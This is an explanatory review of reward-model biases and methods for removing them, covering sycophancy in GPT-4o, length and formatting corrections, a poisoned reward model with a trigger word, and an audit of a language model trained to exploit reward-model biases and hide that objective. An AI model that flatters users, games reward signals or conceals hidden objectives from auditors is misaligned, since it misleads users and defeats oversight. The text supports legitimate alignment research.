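Agreement with the user, or sycophancy, is harder to separate from length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because disagreeing politely takes more words. When the researchers asked for a simple verdict, they found no reliable link between endorsement and length.

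In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

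OpenAI's offline evaluations and its trials with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The user trials were a weak check for excessive agreeableness, since an agreeable answer can please trial users for the same reason that it earns a thumbs-up. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so we have only its own estimate of how much they contributed to the problem.

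### When length carries content

A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains something the shorter one left out. Suppose half of the longer answers include a necessary step that the shorter ones omit, and these win 80% of the time. The other half add only padding and win 50% of the time. Longer answers then win 65% of all pairs, as before, even though the raters don't care about length.

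A reward model that can detect the missing step would learn to score an answer ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher for adding the step and no higher for adding padding. Its scores would still correlate with length. A developer who saw that longer answers scored 0.69 higher on average might subtract 0.69 from the score of every longer answer to remove the "length bias". The table shows the result.

| Longer answer contains | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | Predicted win rate after correction | Real win rate |
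|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing step | 1.39 | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Only padding | 0 | −0.69 | 33% | 50% |

The average score no longer depends on length, so the reward model would pass a check for correlation between the two. But the model had no length bias before the correction, and the correction damaged it. It now gives half as much credit for the missing step and penalises harmless padding.

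Testing for reliance on length requires changing an answer's length without changing its content. Adding padding is fairly easy, but shortening an answer without losing content is hard, and raters may disagree about whether an extra example is content or padding. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "overcorrection" for a correction that lowers true quality without affecting any other unwanted cue. They note that rescaling can fix a correction that was too large, but generally not one that removed useful information.

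### Suppressing one cue and strengthening another

Even if a developer removes exactly the right amount of length bias from a reward model, another bias can then make the model score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a long one and 1.2 for a confident one. A long, hedged, correct answer gets 1.5 points and beats a short, confident, wrong answer, which gets 1.2. Without the length term, the correct answer gets only 1 point and loses, because the length bias no longer offsets the confidence bias.

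Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of a larger reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | Without strong length penalty | With strong length penalty |
|---|---|---|
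| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which has open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

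It is less clear how the penalty lowered accuracy. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out a fact. Overcorrection could therefore explain part of the loss. Under the researchers' definition, the whole case is still substitution, because another unwanted cue changed and quality fell. They classify the possible outcomes as follows.

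| True quality | Other unwanted cues stay the same | Another unwanted cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They also proved that a fixed set of test answers can't always distinguish these outcomes. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different starting language models. Training leads to success in one case, and to contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection in the other three. Yet every benchmark computed from the test answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of each answer. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

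Re-testing published corrections suggests that the problem also occurs outside constructed cases. One method, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores vary with length across all answers and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the best reward models now tended to give higher scores to shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than it had been before the correction, in either direction. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation among those answers is the one that affects its choices. On mathematics problems, one reward model's selections became 3.6 points less accurate after the correction.

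Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning. Twelve reported that answers improved after selection or training with the corrected reward, but didn't measure enough other cues to rule out substitution of one cue for another. None provided all the evidence needed to establish success. They recommend using a corrected reward to select answers or train at least two different language models, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. These tests can rule out substitution only for the cues measured.

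### Removing formatting features

Sun and colleagues propose SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders to remove a bias from a reward model without retraining it. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 answers with Markdown formatting, and a plain version of each that differed only in lacking the formatting marks. They ran both versions through a reward model and looked for autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They scored each feature by dividing the average difference in activation by its variance, after rescaling both.

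They selected the ten highest-scoring features and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Most of the best candidates were in layers 1 to 3, including one that responded to the asterisks that mark bold type. The search stopped at layer 9 because the autoencoders, which came from the Llama 3.1 base model, reconstructed the reward models' activations well only up to that layer.

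The table gives the average RM-Bench accuracy of six reward models built on Llama 3.1. The last row shows a simpler method that subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy, as expected if the models had been getting some easy pairs right because of their formatting. Accuracy on Normal changed little, which suggests that the models could still judge content. But the gap between Easy and Hard shrank only from 42 points to 30. The rest of the gap may remain because other features also carry information about formatting, or because other cues accompany formatting in the benchmark.

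Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that debiasing is effective only if the activations are first separated into sparse features. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the simpler method subtracts the same vector from every answer, formatted or plain. In a purely linear network, that would change every score equally and leave the rankings unchanged. The subtraction can affect rankings only through the network's non-linear steps, so some damage isn't surprising. A fairer comparison would remove only each answer's own component along the formatting direction.

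Features found in one reward model also worked differently in another. When Sun and colleagues applied the features from a Skywork model to the Tulu model, accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, which alone would have looked like the method's greatest success, but accuracy on Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Tulu now did better when the wrong answer had the better formatting, so the edit had reversed the bias.

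In a smaller test, adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the same procedure then raised it to 66.0%.

### Rewordings that flip a preference

SteerRM requires someone to suspect a cue and write pairs that isolate it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for any rewording that reverses which of two answers a reward model scores higher. It uses gradients to find the words that most affect each answer's score, prompts GPT-4o to replace them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the worse answer scores higher. A second test appends a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. A third inserts a trigger word into the prompt of a deliberately poisoned model.

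The study then trained a small classifier to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals. For paraphrases that fooled a Skywork reward model on questions about harmlessness, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time with autoencoder features but only 50.9% with raw activations. On questions about truthfulness, it was right 85.3% of the time with autoencoder features and 68.1% with raw activations.

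This is strong evidence that the autoencoder makes some difference easier to detect, but the difference may not be instability. The original pairs had not gone through GPT-4o, so the classifier could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting. Paraphrases that left the preference unchanged would be a useful control. If the classifier flagged them too, it would be detecting paraphrases instead of mistakes.

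The repairs worked much better for added phrases than for paraphrases. One repair learns a correction to the score from all the autoencoder features. The table shows how often this repair restored the right choice on the harmlessness questions, where accuracy on the altered pairs started at 0% by design.

| Reward model | Paraphrases | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 81.3% |
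| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Beaver 7B | 65.3% | 100.0% |

Suppressing the most affected features did somewhat better on paraphrases for the two Skywork models, at 29.5% and 44.0%, but it lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on a general benchmark from 83.0% to 59.6%. In the poisoned model, the same method restored 95.1% of the choices that the trigger word had reversed. Features can apparently isolate a single distinctive word or phrase, while a paraphrase spreads its effect over many ordinary words. Cues that are spread out in this way are probably more common in real ratings.

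### Editing the reward head

BiasReducer changes only the weights w of the reward head. Liu and colleagues train an encoder with one assigned dimension for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. The encoder learns length, for example, from natural differences in word count and from answers that have been deliberately lengthened or shortened. The method then finds the direction C in which the representation varies with that attribute, and edits the weights to

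w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C.

With λ = 1, the reward head no longer responds to changes along C. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, content and length, and w = (2, 1). If C is (0, 1), the edit gives (2, 0), which is ideal. But if longer answers in the data also tend to have better content, C might be (0.6, 0.8). The edit then gives (0.8, −0.6), which removes most of the credit for content and penalises length. Correlated concepts cause the same problem for concept vectors. With λ = 0.5, the result is (1.4, 0.2), a better compromise.

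Liu and colleagues therefore choose λ separately for each attribute and limit how much the edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, the method estimates which attributes most affect the scores and applies the edits for those attributes, without data on which answers people preferred.

Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard part, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set where style conflicts with human preferences, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Retraining the models with an existing method for reducing reward hacking gave 56.8%, 37.6% and 71.6%. These benchmarks target stylistic biases, so a model that had learned to penalize good style could also score well on some of them. The Tulu result shows why Easy scores would also be useful.

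When Liu and colleagues edited the reward head along feature directions from the autoencoder's encoder instead of C, the gains from a single edit fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to about half a point on each benchmark. A feature that detects an attribute well therefore may not give the best direction for removing the attribute's influence.

Liu and colleagues also trained two language models on the original and edited scores of one reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the models' answers for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

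| Language model and training | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

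This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because it shows what happens when a language model's outputs are optimized against the edited reward. Verbosity and sycophancy fell together, so the edit didn't reduce one by increasing the other. But these measures don't include stated confidence or a factual test such as TriviaQA, where Lamparth and colleagues found the harm from their length penalty. A language model acting as judge may also miss confident mistakes.

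### Changing the training or the data

Yang and colleagues' CausalRM is designed to keep unintended cues out of the score from the start. It splits the representation h into two parts. The reward head can use only the "causal" part, while the "non-causal" part is meant to hold attributes such as length. One network learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the prediction fail. Another network must be able to rebuild h from both parts, so that neither becomes empty.

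Nobody has to name a cue in advance, but nothing in the preference data identifies a cue such as length as non-causal. If longer answers win 65% of pairs, length helps predict people's choices, so the training objective favors moving it out of the non-causal part and into the causal part, which the reward head uses. The method also limits how much information the causal part can hold, which may discard some weak cues, whether or not they are intended.

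CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted cue. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it independently to each answer, the answer with the phrase was preferred in 16 out of 17 pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, they added it equally often to both kinds of answer.

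| Reward model | Accuracy with planted phrase | Change from training on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| InfoRM, which only limits the information | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

InfoRM's result suggests that limiting information provides much of the protection and that splitting the representation adds more. However, the phrase is an odd stand-in for sycophancy, since an answer can begin with it and still contradict the user. A real tendency to agree is spread through the whole answer and may be harder to discard.

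CausalRM also improved the language models trained on its scores. They correctly answered 74.0% of mathematics problems like those used in training, compared with 67.8% for models trained with a standard reward model and 72.5% for those trained with GoalRM, the best alternative. Models trained with InfoRM got only 48.0% right, although InfoRM was just 1.8 points less accurate than the standard reward model at judging pairs. A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs was therefore a poor guide to what the language model would learn.

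In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) change the data instead. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to the pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss but without a separate reward model. DPO replaces r with an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which is high when the trained model (π) gives an answer a higher probability than the starting model (π_ref) did.

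They add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an unwanted cue, and label each answer the winner half the time. In the length example, adding as many ties as ordinary pairs would lower the longer answer's win rate from 65% to 57.5%, and the fitted gap from 0.62 to 0.30.

Ties help more when the model's current gap between the two answers is larger. If the gap is m, the strength of the tie's effect on training is proportional to tanh(m/2). This is 0 if the model already treats the answers equally, 0.30 for a gap of 0.62, and 0.91 for a gap of 3. Moya and colleagues therefore train on the ties with the largest gaps. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this is the best choice for anyone who knows only the gaps.

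They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, went with the better hotel in training but the worse one in the test. In the other task, the model had to prefer safe answers, which usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties.

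The researchers could make reliable ties because they controlled the cues. Deleting an emoji doesn't change an answer's content, but shortening the answer might, so whoever constructs the ties still faces the difficulty of deciding what counts as content. The methods differ mainly in the stage at which someone has to make that decision.

| Method | What it changes | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|
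| SteerRM | Internal features during scoring | Pairs that differ only in the suspected cue |
| BiasReducer | Weights of the reward head | A list of attributes, with examples of each |
| CausalRM | Training of the reward model | No list of cues |
| Selective Tie Learning | Preference data | A way to change the cue but not the quality |

CausalRM requires the least from its users, but they also have the least control over what it removes. If raters reward a justified warning only slightly, CausalRM could remove the warning along with the padding.

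### An audit of a model that exploits reward models

All of these methods start with a reward model or its data, but an auditor may have only the finished language model and not know what its training rewarded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model to test whether auditors could find this out.

Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher ratings when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that this second stage had left out, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever the documents described reward models as rating highly.

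Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to its weights and training data and discovered the hidden objective, using between them sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The game shows that deeper access can matter, but it does not show how much interpretability added to searching the data. The successful teams had access to both methods, and the training data contained documents that openly described the biases. A keyword search could find those documents once someone thought to look for text about reward models. Autoencoder features could help by suggesting that topic, and they would be more useful to an auditor who had the weights but not the data.

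In real preference data, no document states that raters like long or agreeable answers. That preference appears only as a pattern across thousands of choices, and a text search can't find it unless someone already has a candidate cue to count. An auditor could use internal features as a source of candidates, like the automatic search of RewardBench2, and then add or remove the suspected cue in real answers to see whether the reward model's scores change.
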